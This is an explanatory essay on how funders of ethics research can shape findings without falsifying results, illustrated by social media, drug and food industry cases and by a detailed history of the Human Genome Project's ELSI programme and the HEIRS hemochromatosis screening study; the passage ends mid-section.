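# Ethics research paid for by the technology it studies, from the genome project to AI developers

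## How a funder can shape research without changing a single result

People who build a powerful technology often pay for research on its ethics and harms. The US Human Genome Project, the public programme to read the whole of human DNA, reserved part of its budget to study the project's ethical and social effects. Drug companies have paid bioethicists. AI developers now give grants to university researchers, hire some of their own critics and decide which outsiders may see their data.

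The builders of a technology are both attractive and problematic as funders of ethics research because they are closest to what is being studied. They have money, access to the product and records of how people use it, but they also have a reason to prefer some findings to others. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which gathers the views of experts in AI safety and ethics, puts great weight on the industry's research talent and its large-scale data about AI systems in use. Several of the same experts doubted the rigour and neutrality of companies' research. One of them, a policy manager at a non-profit, responds by funding student fellowships at universities.

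Critics usually call what they fear capture, the process by which people meant to examine an organisation come to serve its interests, whether or not they intend to. Unintended capture deserves more attention than it usually gets. Bribery and faked data do happen, but most of the influence takes other forms. In drug research, trials that a manufacturer sponsors favour its product more often than independent trials do, yet Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) point out in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* that the sponsored trials do at least as well on the standard checks of quality. The bias must therefore come from something those checks don't measure.

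### What a funder can control

A funder may have power over five things. The first is money: whether the work gets any, how much, and whether it continues next year. The second is which questions the researchers may or must study. The third is data and access, which determine what the researchers can see, from user records to the inner workings of a system. The fourth is publication, where a funder may be able to approve, delay or stop a paper. The fifth is careers, since a funder can influence who gets hired, who publishes enough to win a professorship, and who ends up editing the journals.

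Research can have one of these five kinds of independence and lack another. A company can fund research without conditions and still own the only data worth studying, and a researcher who takes no money from anyone may need that company's permission to download a dataset. A promise of independence therefore means little unless readers know which of the five kinds it covers.

A funder's influence also depends on its relation to the scholar. A scholar with a grant still works for a university, which pays the salary and normally protects the right to publish. The funder's power is in choosing who gets the grant and whether to renew it. An embedded ethicist or social scientist works inside the technical team and sees decisions up close while they are still open, but depends on the team's goodwill every day. A company employee can see the most but has the weakest protection, because one organisation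 sets the questions, grants access, approves papers and decides on promotion.

### Research that stays inside the company

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can influence research on their own products. Most of its examples come from social media, and few involve fraud.

The simplest method is to bury internal research. Manufacturers tend to learn of a harm before anyone else. Asbestos companies saw lung disease among their own workers, and Exxon's scientists accurately forecast global warming from the late 1970s, but the companies kept quiet. Online platforms are even better placed to notice harm because they routinely record what their users do. Their researchers generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents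 to support their allegation that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children on its apps and virtual-reality headsets. They also reported that Meta's lawyers advised researchers not to collect such sensitive data. Meta said any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. If the employees are right, the legal advice is more effective than deletion because it leaves no findings to leak.

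Bak-Coleman and colleagues take such leaks as a sign that much more work is hidden. That is plausible, but no one can tell from leaks how much more.

A funder can also shape research by choosing which results to publish. Meta's researchers have published findings that Facebook helps people after a bereavement, is associated with longer life and increases voter turnout. Each finding may well be true, but outsiders can't see any results Meta left unpublished. In 2023 Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the platform removed a set of hate organisations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, so outsiders can't tell whether this was the first measure the company tried or the twentieth. If a company tests twenty useless measures at the usual 5% threshold, it should expect about one of them to show an effect by luck.

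Design bias comes in earlier, through the choices that every study requires. Twitter (now X) tested whether notes written by users could slow the spread of misleading posts, and found that people engaged less with a post once it carried a note. The researchers counted only what happened after the note appeared. Most of the sharing had already taken place by then, so counting all of it would have made the notes look much less effective. In a common type of experiment, volunteers leave a platform for a few weeks. If depression or political extremism builds up over years of use, a short break will probably not undo it, and the experiment will show little harm.

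Preregistration is supposed to limit this kind of freedom by having researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses and planned analyses before anyone analyses the data. It works less well when a company can test several designs in private and preregister the one it likes.

### Choosing among honest researchers

People distrust a company's internal research. Work by university scientists carries more authority, and a company can influence it without asking any scientist to do anything differently. In 2017, the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner described how a funder can do this by supporting researchers whose methods or views already suit it, which they called industrial selection.

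Their example is a group of heart drugs. Irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, often precede heart attacks, so some researchers reasoned that suppressing them with a drug would save lives. Others doubted it. Nobody on either side did anything unethical. Drug companies funded the researchers who believed in the drugs, whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and many of those researchers became prominent because of that funding. But the drugs made death more likely, and thousands of patients had died by the time this evidence came out.

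Another account, which leaves out the money, is that doctors trusted an incomplete theory of why hearts stop. The two accounts are compatible. Wrong theories are common in science, and selection by funders would explain why this one had so many more resources than its rivals.

Holman and Bruner then built a computer model, which Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto set out in detail. Twenty scientists choose between two treatments, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 45% of the time. Each scientist tries whichever treatment looks better, then updates that opinion on the results, including the results of colleagues in the same network. So far this is a standard model of how a research community learns. Holman and Bruner made three changes:

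- Scientists use different methods, so the same treatment succeeds more often in some hands than in others. A random draw from a bell curve fixes each scientist's tilt, and a wider curve means a more varied community.
- Some scientists produce more results than others. A company funds anyone whose tilt towards its product passes a set threshold, and the funding raises that scientist's output.
- Scientists leave the field, and new ones enter.

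When methods vary enough, even modest funding pulls the community away from agreement on the better treatment. The effect requires a variety of methods, a system that rewards merit, and a funder who is free to choose whom to support. The variety of methods, which philosophers of science usually recommend as a protection against bias, here gives the funder a range of researchers to choose from.

Suppose 100 research groups study whether a product does harm, and each publishes one paper. Fifty use a method that finds harm 80% of the time, and fifty use one that finds it 20% of the time, so half of the papers report harm. A funder then doubles the output of the groups that use the 20% method. They now publish 100 papers, of which 20 report harm, while the other groups still publish 50, of which 40 do. The share of papers reporting harm falls to 60 out of 150, or 40%. If universities then refill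 the 100 research posts in proportion to how many papers each method has produced, and the funding continues, the share falls further.

| Stage | Groups using the 80% method | Groups using the 20% method | Papers | Share reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside funder | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Funder doubles output of the 20% method | 50 | 50 | 150 | 40% |
| Posts refilled by output, funding continues | 33 | 67 | 167 | 32% |
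| Posts refilled again, funding continues | 20 | 80 | 180 | 27% |

No researcher has altered a finding. Nor does the literature recover if the funder leaves. Suppose the money stops straight after the first refilling of posts: the share of papers reporting harm settles at 40%, because the people who would have produced the other papers no longer have jobs. (The case leaves open which method is the better one. If the 20% method happens to be right, the funder has improved the literature by accident.)

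Refilling posts makes the damage last, though it looks like ordinary good practice. Giving public grants to productive scientists looks like good practice too, but when Holman and Bruner added a public agency that did this to their model, the bias grew stronger, because the productive scientists were now the ones the company had picked. An agency that ignored company-funded work when it judged productivity did help, but it would have to know who had taken company money, and disclosure is patchy.

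Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto objected that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows every scientist's bias in advance, which no real company does. They built a version with 100 scientists in which the company has to learn, round by round, from the results it has paid for. The company still disrupted the scientists' agreement on the truth, and when their methods varied widely enough, it could lead them to accept the false answer. But in this version only funded scientists produce results, which favors the company, because a sole funder pays for all the evidence. When a second funder gave out money at random, the scientists usually settled on the truth, though more slowly and not in every run. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest exploring a lottery among proposals that have passed a quality check as a remedy.

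Selection may be weaker in some fields than in others. Beyermann (2025) argues in *Bending pharmaceutical science* that the rules a drug must satisfy before sale restrict the variety of methods, which leaves industry less room to influence the research. All of this is evidence that the mechanism can work, but simulations can't show how often it does.

### True findings about something else

A funder can also pay for good research on other causes of a harm linked to its product. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) is named for the practice of funding and sharing accurate, often excellent research that draws attention away from the funder's product. Coca-Cola supported research on exercise and body weight, including that of a group called the Global Energy Balance Network. Tobacco companies publicised research on asbestos and air pollution as causes of lung disease. In the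 mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry funded studies of dietary fat's role in heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded studies of sugar's role.

O'Connor and Freeborn use a small probability model to show why even a rational reader is vulnerable. Suppose a reader is 60% confident that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 40% confident that inactivity does. On learning that obesity has risen, the reader should become more confident of both, at about 77% and 52% under the model's assumed causal strengths. Sound research then makes the reader certain that inactivity leads to obesity. Because inactivity now explains some of the rise, the reader's confidence that sugary drinks lead to obesity should fall from 77% to about 63%.

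This reader seems to have learned something true and adjusted their view correctly. The harm comes from the supply of evidence. A reader who receives many studies on exercise and few on soda will end up with a distorted picture, however carefully they reason. Distraction is often also a form of selection, as when Coca-Cola promoted academics who already favoured its message about exercise.

Technology research that looks for causes of harm outside the product usually looks at the user. A 2015 study by Facebook researchers argued that users' own choices contributed more to polarisation than the algorithm did. Google, Facebook and Twitter have funded or assisted research on labels and "nudges" to stop people sharing bad content. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that industry ties are common in research on users who share misinformation and uncommon in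 research on the dynamics of the platforms. This pattern is consistent with companies using research to draw attention away from their platforms, but it does not prove that they do.

### Who gets the data

Part of that pattern may exist simply because researchers study what they can get data on. In the mid-2010s, most social media companies let academics collect data through automated interfaces. They restricted this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Meta has since closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used, and X told some academics to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Even the old interfaces mostly provided data on what users posted and shared, and little on what the platforms showed them.

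Selective access means that a company gives access only to some researchers, on its own terms. Meta's 2020 election study with outside academics required the company's approval for every experimental design. In a later project on teenagers' well-being, run with the non-profit Center for Open Science, four selected labs get data about young users but may not request the specific content those users saw. Meta's internal research had linked harm to particular kinds of content, such as posts about body standards, so the labs can't test the most likely cause. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call arrangements like these performative collaboration, meaning that they put the company's practical aims ahead of good research.

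Bad data can do similar damage even when nobody intends it. Academics in Social Science One, an earlier Meta data-sharing programme, waited almost two years for a dataset. They had already produced several papers when it emerged that the dataset left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nothing indicates that Meta did this on purpose, but the academics had no other source to check the data against.

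A company can also influence which researchers advance by choosing who gets its data, much as a funder does by choosing who gets money. Leading journals favor very large datasets, so researchers with access have more success publishing in them, and some go on to edit and review for those journals.

### The case for taking the money

None of this shows that scholars should refuse the funding. One reason to accept it is that the work may not otherwise get done. Meta reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while US federal grants for the study of misinformation and disinformation came to $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration. (Only a small part of Meta's spending can have gone to studying effects on people, but even that would be a lot.) Another is that access can make research better, because some questions can't be answered without the company's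 records, and people inside the company can sometimes change the product. Despite their criticism, Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject an absolute firewall between industry and universities for similar reasons.

Some systematic evidence supports them. *What, Me Worry?* (2021) compares two groups of scholars who study industry funding but barely read each other's work. Specialists in research policy, mostly from economics departments and business schools, find that academics who work with companies publish more papers, and in better journals, at least until such projects take up more than 30 to 40% of their work. They also find that researchers with industry funding were twice as likely to refuse requests for data or materials, and to delay publication. Philosophers of science usually start from a known disaster, which helps explain why they find corruption nearly everywhere.

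Neither counting papers nor collecting disasters can measure this kind of influence. The funder in the invented case above would count as a success by number of papers, since output rose from 100 to 150. A collection of disasters gives little evidence of how common they are.

Whether the funder needs the truth probably matters more. An oil company that pays for geology wants to know where the oil is, and a wrong answer costs it money. The incentives change when research could lead to a rule that restricts a profitable product, as research on a technology's harms nearly always could. A company may still want an honest answer so that it can fix the product or prepare for a lawsuit, but it has much less reason to want that answer published.

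## The Human Genome Project's ethics budget and the end of its working group

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003. Two US agencies led the American effort: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for medical research, and the Department of Energy, which had taken up genetics to measure the effects of low-level radiation. Both also paid scholars to study how the project might affect people. This field became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications, and its money came from a set-aside, a fixed share of the project's budget. No large American science programme had reserved money for such research before. The NIH set-aside still exists, and US law guarantees it. A working group was supposed to turn the research into policy, but it had no such guarantee and was gone by 1997, after a fight with the project's director.

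### A promise made at a press conference

James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and was the first head of the NIH side of the project, announced the set-aside to reporters in autumn 1988, apparently without clearing it with anyone. *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (Juengst, 1996) gives the date as 1 October and describes Watson as answering a reporter's question. Eric Juengst, a bioethicist, ran the ELSI grants office at NIH from 1990 to 1994, so his is an insider's account. *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'* (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes two press conferences, one in September, when Watson promised to emphasise ethics, and another days later, when he named a figure of up to 3% of the budget. That would explain why some accounts give September and others October.

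Congress had not asked for this, and according to Juengst the subcommittee that funds NIH was as surprised as the scientists. But Watson had taken part in an earlier public fight over genetics. In the 1970s biologists had learned to splice DNA from one species into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on their own safety rules. Science for the People, a group of critical scientists, compared this to asking the tobacco industry to limit cigarettes. Watson came to think the public's fears were overblown.

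Karabin and colleagues interpret Watson's 1988 offer this way. Two official studies of the genome project had already raised the prospect of genetic discrimination and the commercial use of genes. At a congressional hearing that Watson attended, the bioethicist Thomas Murray urged Congress and federal agencies to encourage research on such problems. The project's supporters were asking for about $3 billion over 15 years and needed a response to these concerns.

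Watson's sincerity is hard to judge. According to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022), Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the working group, reported that he said at a meeting on genetics policy, "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done." He may have been joking. Other evidence suggests he was sincere. He defended the spending inside NIH, where a senior official asked him in 1990 why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Watson answered that the cat was already out of the bag, and the official replied, "Why put the cat on TV?" A member of the group also told Hanna (1995, *Society's Choices*) that Watson felt strongly about including Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist who was sceptical of the project.

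The Department of Energy had planned nothing similar. At a Senate hearing in 1989, Senator Al Gore of Tennessee told one of its officials that the decision on reserving money would be "a signal of whether you are really taken seriously". The department hesitated for months, and Watson warned that Congress would "chop your head off". The department then committed 3% of its genome research budget to ethics research.

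### A guaranteed share

NIH began by spending 3% of its genome grants budget on ethics research and reached 5% in 1991. In June 1993 Congress made the practice law, requiring NIH's genome centre to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on such research. The centre, which became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) in 1997, applies the rule to its grant spending.

The NIH programme had $1.57 million in fiscal 1990. By the end of fiscal 1999, NHGRI had spent more than $58 million on ELSI work and the Department of Energy had spent $18.2 million. These totals come from *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000), by the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group (ERPEG), a panel of outside advisers to the two agencies. The Department of Energy ended its programme once the first genome sequence was complete. NHGRI's programme reached $23 million in 2021,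 out of a grants budget of $437 million.

Dolan and colleagues give the share for each year from 2018 to 2021, and it never left the range of 5.1% to 5.4%. So the legal minimum has worked as something close to a maximum too. (Watson had once suggested that spending could rise to 10%.)

Still, a legal minimum is a strong safeguard for the money, because a director who disliked the findings could not cut the total in response. OpenAI later promised a share of its computing power for safety research, but no law required it to keep the promise. But a fixed share also gives ELSI scholars as a group a reason to want genome science to prosper, since their funding rises when the science gets more money. It also does not determine who gets the grants or what they study.

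### Grants for scholars and a group for policy

Most of the money funded research grants, which scholars anywhere in the country could apply for. Applicants proposed their own questions, a panel of outside reviewers scored the proposals, and the genome centre's advisory council reviewed them again. Juengst considered this the programme's main protection, because it kept researchers as far from government influence as publicly funded researchers can be.

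Some grantees used the money to examine the project itself. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner wrote about how it set its priorities, and Dorothy Nelkin critiqued the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work. At the end of a review meeting, one geneticist called the project the only federal science programme "that feeds the dogs that bite it". Officials did once cancel a conference grant that reviewers had approved, but they reinstated it after the cancellation caused a national controversy.

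Nobody could use ELSI money to study whether the genome project was worth its cost compared with other uses of public funds. Juengst admits this and thinks it may be right, since the people running a project are poor judges of its priority. Those running the programme also had little interest in whether it was drawing ethicists away from more pressing problems in medicine. When someone asked the geneticist Eric Lander whether the genome project would distort research in molecular biology, he answered that it was "much more likely to distort research in bioethics".

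The working group was much less secure. It began in 1989 under Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist who studied Huntington's disease, and its members were experts in fields such as law, ethics and genetics. They advised both agencies on the grants and had to develop policy options on questions such as what insurers and employers might do with genetic test results. The agencies paid for the group's work from their administrative budgets, outside the set-aside. The genome centre's director could dismiss any of the original members except Wexler at will, and the group had no research staff.

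The working group still got some things done. In 1991 it asked the federal commission that polices job discrimination to apply a new disability law to genetic tests. The commission refused at first but agreed by 1995, after long negotiations that included ELSI grantees. In 1993 the group's task force on insurance concluded that insurers should not refuse anyone health cover because of their past, present or future health, including genetic information. Hillary Clinton used this argument in her case for health-care reform, but the reform failed in Congress.

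### A commission or an "un-commission"

Many people in Washington doubted that such a group could make policy. In April 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations reported that the ELSI programmes were well designed to support research but had no process for turning results into recommendations to Congress. It called for an independent advisory commission, funded with part of the ELSI grant money.

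Hanna, a science policy consultant, argued against relying on grants. She said that when grants shape the agenda, only people who can write a grant application can influence it, and that academics "can be dangerously naive when it comes to public policy". The first awards, totalling nearly $900,000, went to eight white men. Grantees published in journals that few legislators read, and often too late to matter. She preferred the President's Commission of the early 1980s, which had held public hearings and written readable reports on medical ethics. She also disliked the idea of making the working group a permanent commission under the genome centre, because it might look like a fox guarding a chicken coop.

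Juengst defended the opposite idea, which he called the "un-commission". He argued that the programme should keep paying scattered scholars and let them take their findings to whichever hospital, journal, agency or legislature could use them. His best example concerns research on families with inherited diseases. Scientists disagreed about whether to recruit a patient's relatives through the patient, and whether to alter a family tree before publishing it so that nobody could recognise the family. The working group had not listed either question as a priority. Scientists and patients' groups raised them at an ELSI conference in February 1991.

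A follow-up meeting in June 1992 found that research teams had written their own rules, which contradicted each other. Within about a year and a half, the NIH office that protects research subjects had added a chapter on family studies to the guidebook it supplies to every research ethics board in the country. An alliance of patients' groups then rewrote the chapter's points as questions for families to ask researchers, and no commission had planned any of these steps.

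Juengst also argued that commissions are short-lived and captive to politics, and he was probably right. The Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 1985, never issued a report because the members of Congress who oversaw it could not agree about abortion. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission lasted from 1996 to 2001, whereas the ELSI grants have run for more than 35 years.

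The weakness of an un-commission is that no one in particular is responsible for raising questions that are urgent and awkward for the project. The working group tried to raise such questions in the mid-1990s.

### The fight over the working group

Francis Collins, a physician and geneticist, took over from Watson in 1993 and at first strengthened the group. He urged it to act as a policy body, paid for two professional staff out of the budget for his new genome laboratories, and brought in clinicians, lay members and genome scientists. Juengst thought this was a mistake because it encouraged people to expect a commission and drew attention away from scholars outside the group. He also noticed that staff had to defend historical and philosophical studies at greater and greater length, even after reviewers had approved them. Andrews later recalled a funding round in which all but one of the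 projects concerned two genes that Collins's own research group was studying. If both accounts are right, the centre influenced which questions were studied even in the part of the programme that the law protected.

Andrews succeeded Wexler as chair in 1995. She objected that Collins had added a genome scientist as a voting member without a nomination or vote by the group, and said he had "begun to stack" it. Karabin and colleagues add that the centre limited the group's budget and number of meetings. Some genome scientists, though, had complained for years that the group was losing touch with genetics. One said "let Hillary pay for it" about the group's interest in health-care reform.

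The open break came over behavioural genetics, the study of how genes affect behaviour and abilities. The group had planned an anthology on its social implications, but Collins vetoed it early in 1996. According to Karabin and colleagues, he and his staff argued that the genome project had nothing to do with race or behavioural genetics.

They also delayed a statement on *The Bell Curve*, a much-publicised 1994 book in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray attributed differences in IQ between ethnic groups largely to genes. The ELSI Working Group wanted to point out that research on the heritability of intelligence was still in dispute, and that heritable traits are not fixed. Height depends on food as well as genes, and glasses correct inherited short sight. The members also answered Collins's objection by saying that they did not want the project's real successes with disease genes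 to help mistaken genetic claims about other traits "gain undeserved credibility". The statement is fairly mild, so perhaps the centre did not want to be associated with a quarrel about race.

Andrews resigned in February 1996, citing interference in the group's budget and position statements. Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced her, urged the agencies to make the group autonomous. He also thought it absurd to spend 95% on the science and 5% on its social consequences, and asked, "What about 50:50?" Collins denied that he had prevented the group from expressing opinions, but accepted the need for "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission". He was right that the group was not formally independent, which was what Andrews and Duster were complaining about.

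### The evaluation, and two readings of it

On 30 April 1996 Collins and Ari Patrinos, his counterpart at the Department of Energy, appointed a committee to evaluate the working group. A law professor and a geneticist chaired it, and its members included Hilgartner, the sociologist who had written about the project with ELSI funding. An official of the genome centre served as secretary, but the members did the interviewing and drafting.

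The Joint NIH/DOE Committee reported in December. Its members thought the group's task much too broad and its place in government much too low. One of its task forces was technically "a subcommittee of a subcommittee of an advisory council". On the dispute itself they were careful. They recorded "serious concerns" about the group's lack of independence and about staff at the centre failing to share essential information, and then decided that they did not need to settle whether the staff had done so. (Karabin and colleagues write that the evaluation corroborated Andrews's complaint about autonomy, which is somewhat stronger than the committee's own wording.)

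The committee recommended splitting up the work. A small panel would oversee the grants, NIH would coordinate ethics work across its institutes, and a new committee on genetics and public policy would sit in the office of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, the cabinet member responsible for NIH. The genome centre's council endorsed all three recommendations in February 1997. The remaining members of the working group had resigned after the evaluation, expecting the change.

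Critics think the working group was ended to get rid of an independent voice. One person whom Karabin and colleagues interviewed said the centre's leaders "basically managed to kill the working group". The timing fits this view, since the evaluation began within three months of Andrews's resignation, and so does the work of the groups that followed. ERPEG (1997 to 2000), the ELSI Research Advisors (2000 to 2012) and the Genomics and Society Working Group (since 2012) have mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities to the institute's council, and have not run policy task forces as the old group did.

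Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who became directors of the ELSI programme in the 1990s, give a different account in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*. They describe the evaluation as part of routine five-year planning and say the policy work went to people better placed to do it. The committee's written instructions partly support them. There were ordinary reasons for a review, since the project's other working groups had already finished and the government was setting up a national bioethics commission. An advisory committee on genetic testing followed in 1998, and then a broader one, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health, and Society, which lasted until 2011.

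Both readings can be true. The committee had good reasons for wanting policy made higher up, and the group's members had worried for years about their lack of authority. But the new arrangement was less independent than the committee had hoped. It had asked for a body in the Secretary's office, while Dolan and colleagues place the broader committee within NIH's Office of Science Policy. They add that few of the bodies that took over the policy work were truly independent of NIH's priorities. The 1993 law guaranteed money for research proposals but did not protect anyone whose job was to speak on policy.

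### What the money bought

People usually credit ELSI research with a part in NIH's rules for sharing genomic data, the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling that naturally occurring genes are not patentable, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops US health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic grounds. It is hard to say how large a part. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* credits ELSI scholarship with having "contributed momentum" to the discrimination law. This modest claim seems about right, because the insurance industry and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had been studying genetic discrimination at the same time.

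The programme took even longer to influence policy on gene patents. The working group left patents off its early agenda, partly because, as one member told Hanna, members thought other staff at the centre were dealing with them. A dispute over patenting genes then contributed to Watson's resignation. Boyer and McEwen concede that the programme could not do work with a major influence on patent policy until after 2004, when it began to fund larger research centres. The Secretary's advisory committee used findings from ELSI research in a report that became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case. This is the best argument for having moved policy work out of the genome institute, though the result came more than 15 years after the move.

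ELSI research is easier to credit with a result when fewer steps separate the two. In 1995 it became clear that most of the material for the first human genome sequence came from a single anonymous donor. The scientists saw no great problem, but ELSI scholars pointed out that the donor and the donor's relatives might face discrimination if the donor was identified. The agencies then drew up a procedure for recruiting more donors and getting their proper consent. This procedure arguably slowed the research.

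Carrier testing for cystic fibrosis is a similar case. Couples can use the test to learn whether they might have a child with the disease. In 1991 the programme gave eight institutions $1 million to study how best to offer it. The studies supplied the basis for an NIH conference in 1997, and two medical societies based their guidelines on the conference's recommendations. Hanna had predicted in 1995 that the studies would come too late to add much to the policy debate.

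In both cases the funder needed the answer, because a scandal over the donor would have hurt the genome project, and doctors who introduced genetic tests badly would have put patients off genetics. So we can't infer much from these successes about how the programme would handle findings its funder didn't want to hear.

Many of those who describe the programme's achievements have worked for it or received its funding, which is a reason to discount their praise somewhat. Boyer and McEwen helped run it, and Dolan works at a centre that NHGRI funds. But Dolan's co-authors, Sandra Lee and Mildred Cho, also helped write Karabin's far more critical history, so the funding has not stopped them from criticising the programme.

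ERPEG's 2000 review gives the clearest picture of what the research lacked. By then the two agencies had supported more than 285 projects. The panel thought well of them overall, but found that many were surveys and clinical studies and too few used law, history or philosophy to examine wider effects. Economists, anthropologists, and religious and moral philosophers were scarce, and very few lead researchers came from racial or ethnic minorities. The panel also listed behavioural genetics among the subjects that needed more attention, four years after Collins had vetoed the anthology on it.

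Some of this probably came from paperwork, which could put philosophers at a disadvantage even if nobody disapproved of their field. NHGRI used NIH's long standard application for research grants, and ERPEG suspected that it discouraged people who wanted to write theory or try something small. Juengst had noticed a similar problem from inside NIH, where scientists thought a proposal to write a book was quaint.

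Dolan and colleagues suggest another possible cause. The institute wants genomics to reach the clinic, so it may give lower priority to work that does not help with that. This would be a mild public-sector version of the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner described among drug companies. Dolan and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this happens, but they propose a new review of the grants that could look for it.

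### Set-asides abroad, and the American one in 2026

Other countries took up the idea. In 2001 the Dutch government earmarked 4% of a €189 million genomics budget for studying the ethical and social side, and in 2004 the Netherlands Genomics Initiative put 5% of its budget into such work. Norwegian programmes in biotechnology and nanotechnology have reserved between 2% and 5%.

The American set-aside came to $23.53 million in fiscal 2023. About 71% of it paid for research and training that outside scholars had proposed, and 3% for ethicists working inside larger genome studies.

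The programme has continued while NIH changes how it awards grants. On 18 May 2026 the institute's advisory council considered a plan to renew the main ELSI grant calls with only minor changes. The plan, NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026), still invites legal, economic and normative analysis, including some of the work that ERPEG had found scarce. In June NHGRI (2026) posted a forecast of the next call, for fiscal 2028.

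Hutter (2026), writing in *Inside Extramural* in August as the institute's acting director, lists the impact of genomics on society among its continuing concerns. She also reports fewer calls for research on specific topics, a smaller grants staff, and more awards that commit several years of money at once. That last change could affect ELSI scholars even though the 5% is safe. A four-year grant paid this way takes all its money from the first year's budget, so the same $23 million or so will fund fewer new projects while the institute makes the switch.

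## Ethicists placed inside genetics and synthetic biology teams

After the genome project's working group ended in 1997, the genome institute tried to bring ethics closer to science by placing ethics researchers on the teams of large medical studies. Karabin and colleagues call this "embedded ELSI" and trace it to the Hemochromatosis and Iron Overload Screening (HEIRS) Study, a $30 million study of an inherited iron disorder that ran from 2000 to 2006. The funder decided in advance what the HEIRS ethicists would ask. In 2006 two anthropologists began a far more ambitious effort at a new synthetic biology centre in California. They chose their own questions and wanted to change how the biologists worked. Their leader lost his post within a few years.

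### A disease that looked ideal for genetic screening

People with hereditary hemochromatosis absorb too much iron, which builds up in their organs over decades and can cause cirrhosis, diabetes and heart disease. Doctors can treat it simply by drawing blood at regular intervals to remove iron, and patients who start early enough can expect a normal lifespan. But the disease has no symptoms at first, and many patients learn they have it only after serious organ damage.

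In 1996 scientists identified HFE, the gene behind most cases of hemochromatosis among white people. People who inherit its most important variant, C282Y, from both parents are at risk of the disease. A blood test could now detect that risk in a healthy 25-year-old. One interviewee told Karabin and colleagues that genome scientists had held the disease up as "the poster child" for genomics in medicine, because it was easy to treat and seemed to raise few ethical problems.

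Many people with two copies never become ill, so a programme that screened everyone would tell a large number of healthy people that they had a genetic disease, and insurers or employers might discriminate against them. Doctors also had an older test, which detects the overload itself by measuring iron in the blood. In March 1997 the genome institute and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held a workshop on whether to screen. According to NHGRI's *Hereditary Hemochromatosis*, the participants agreed that nobody should yet use the genetic test on the general population, because it had no advantage over the iron test and added unnecessary risk.

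### How the funder wrote the ethics questions

The workshop's recommendations helped shape the study that followed. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), another part of NIH, organised the study with the genome institute's ELSI programme. NHLBI posted a draft plan and invited comments on its design through the *Commerce Business Daily* notice *Hemochromatosis Study* (1998). The final call for proposals, NHLBI's *Iron Overload and Hereditary Hemochromatosis Study* (1998), came out that December and offered contracts. Unlike the holder of an ordinary ELSI grant, a contractor does work that the government has already specified.

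NHLBI wanted 100,000 adult patients from ordinary medical practices, nearly half of them from ethnic minorities. It specified the ethics work in as much detail as the blood tests. A first survey of 2,000 to 4,000 patients had to cover seven subjects, including attitudes to genetic testing, family matters and insurance status. It also had to cover blood donation and past iron treatment, which NHLBI acknowledged were not traditional subjects for an ethics survey. Later surveys would ask patients how they understood their results, how the results had affected their families, and whether anyone had stigmatised or discriminated against them. NHLBI allowed two years from October 2000 for the first survey and until September 2004 for the follow-up.

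NHLBI called the public policy implications of screening "of interest" but thought they "may be beyond the scope of the main study". Bidders could propose side studies on ethics, economics or health policy. Each needed approval from the study's steering committee and NHLBI, and priority went to those that did not interfere with the main objectives.

Karabin and colleagues argue that this design limited the ethicists to studying the experience of being screened, through surveys, and only during set periods of the study. They say this kept the ethicists from effectively questioning whether screening, or the study itself, should go ahead.

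Karabin and colleagues are mostly right, but NHLBI's instructions were broader than they suggest. They write that the design left out people who might have declined to be screened, yet NHLBI told the clinics to try to find out why people refused. NHLBI also asked for in-depth interviews with 20 to 40 people from each of several ethnic groups, at several stages of the study. And it wanted an experiment that would randomly offer 2,000 more patients either the genetic test or the iron test, to compare how acceptable each was. The published study design relied mainly on questionnaires, so some of the narrowing probably happened later, when the research teams wrote the protocol.

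### Three insurance problems among 832 people

HEIRS found what its designers had expected about the gene. Its main result, as reported in NEJM Clinician, was that 299 of 99,711 patients (0.3%) had two copies of C282Y.

The best-known worry about genetic screening was discrimination, and the ethics team tested whether it happened. *Genetic screening for iron overload* (Hall, Barton and colleagues, 2007) followed the 2,253 patients whose results showed they were at risk. Of these, 1,677 came for a clinical examination and 1,154 answered a first questionnaire. A year later, 832 answered a second questionnaire, which asked about problems with jobs or insurance.

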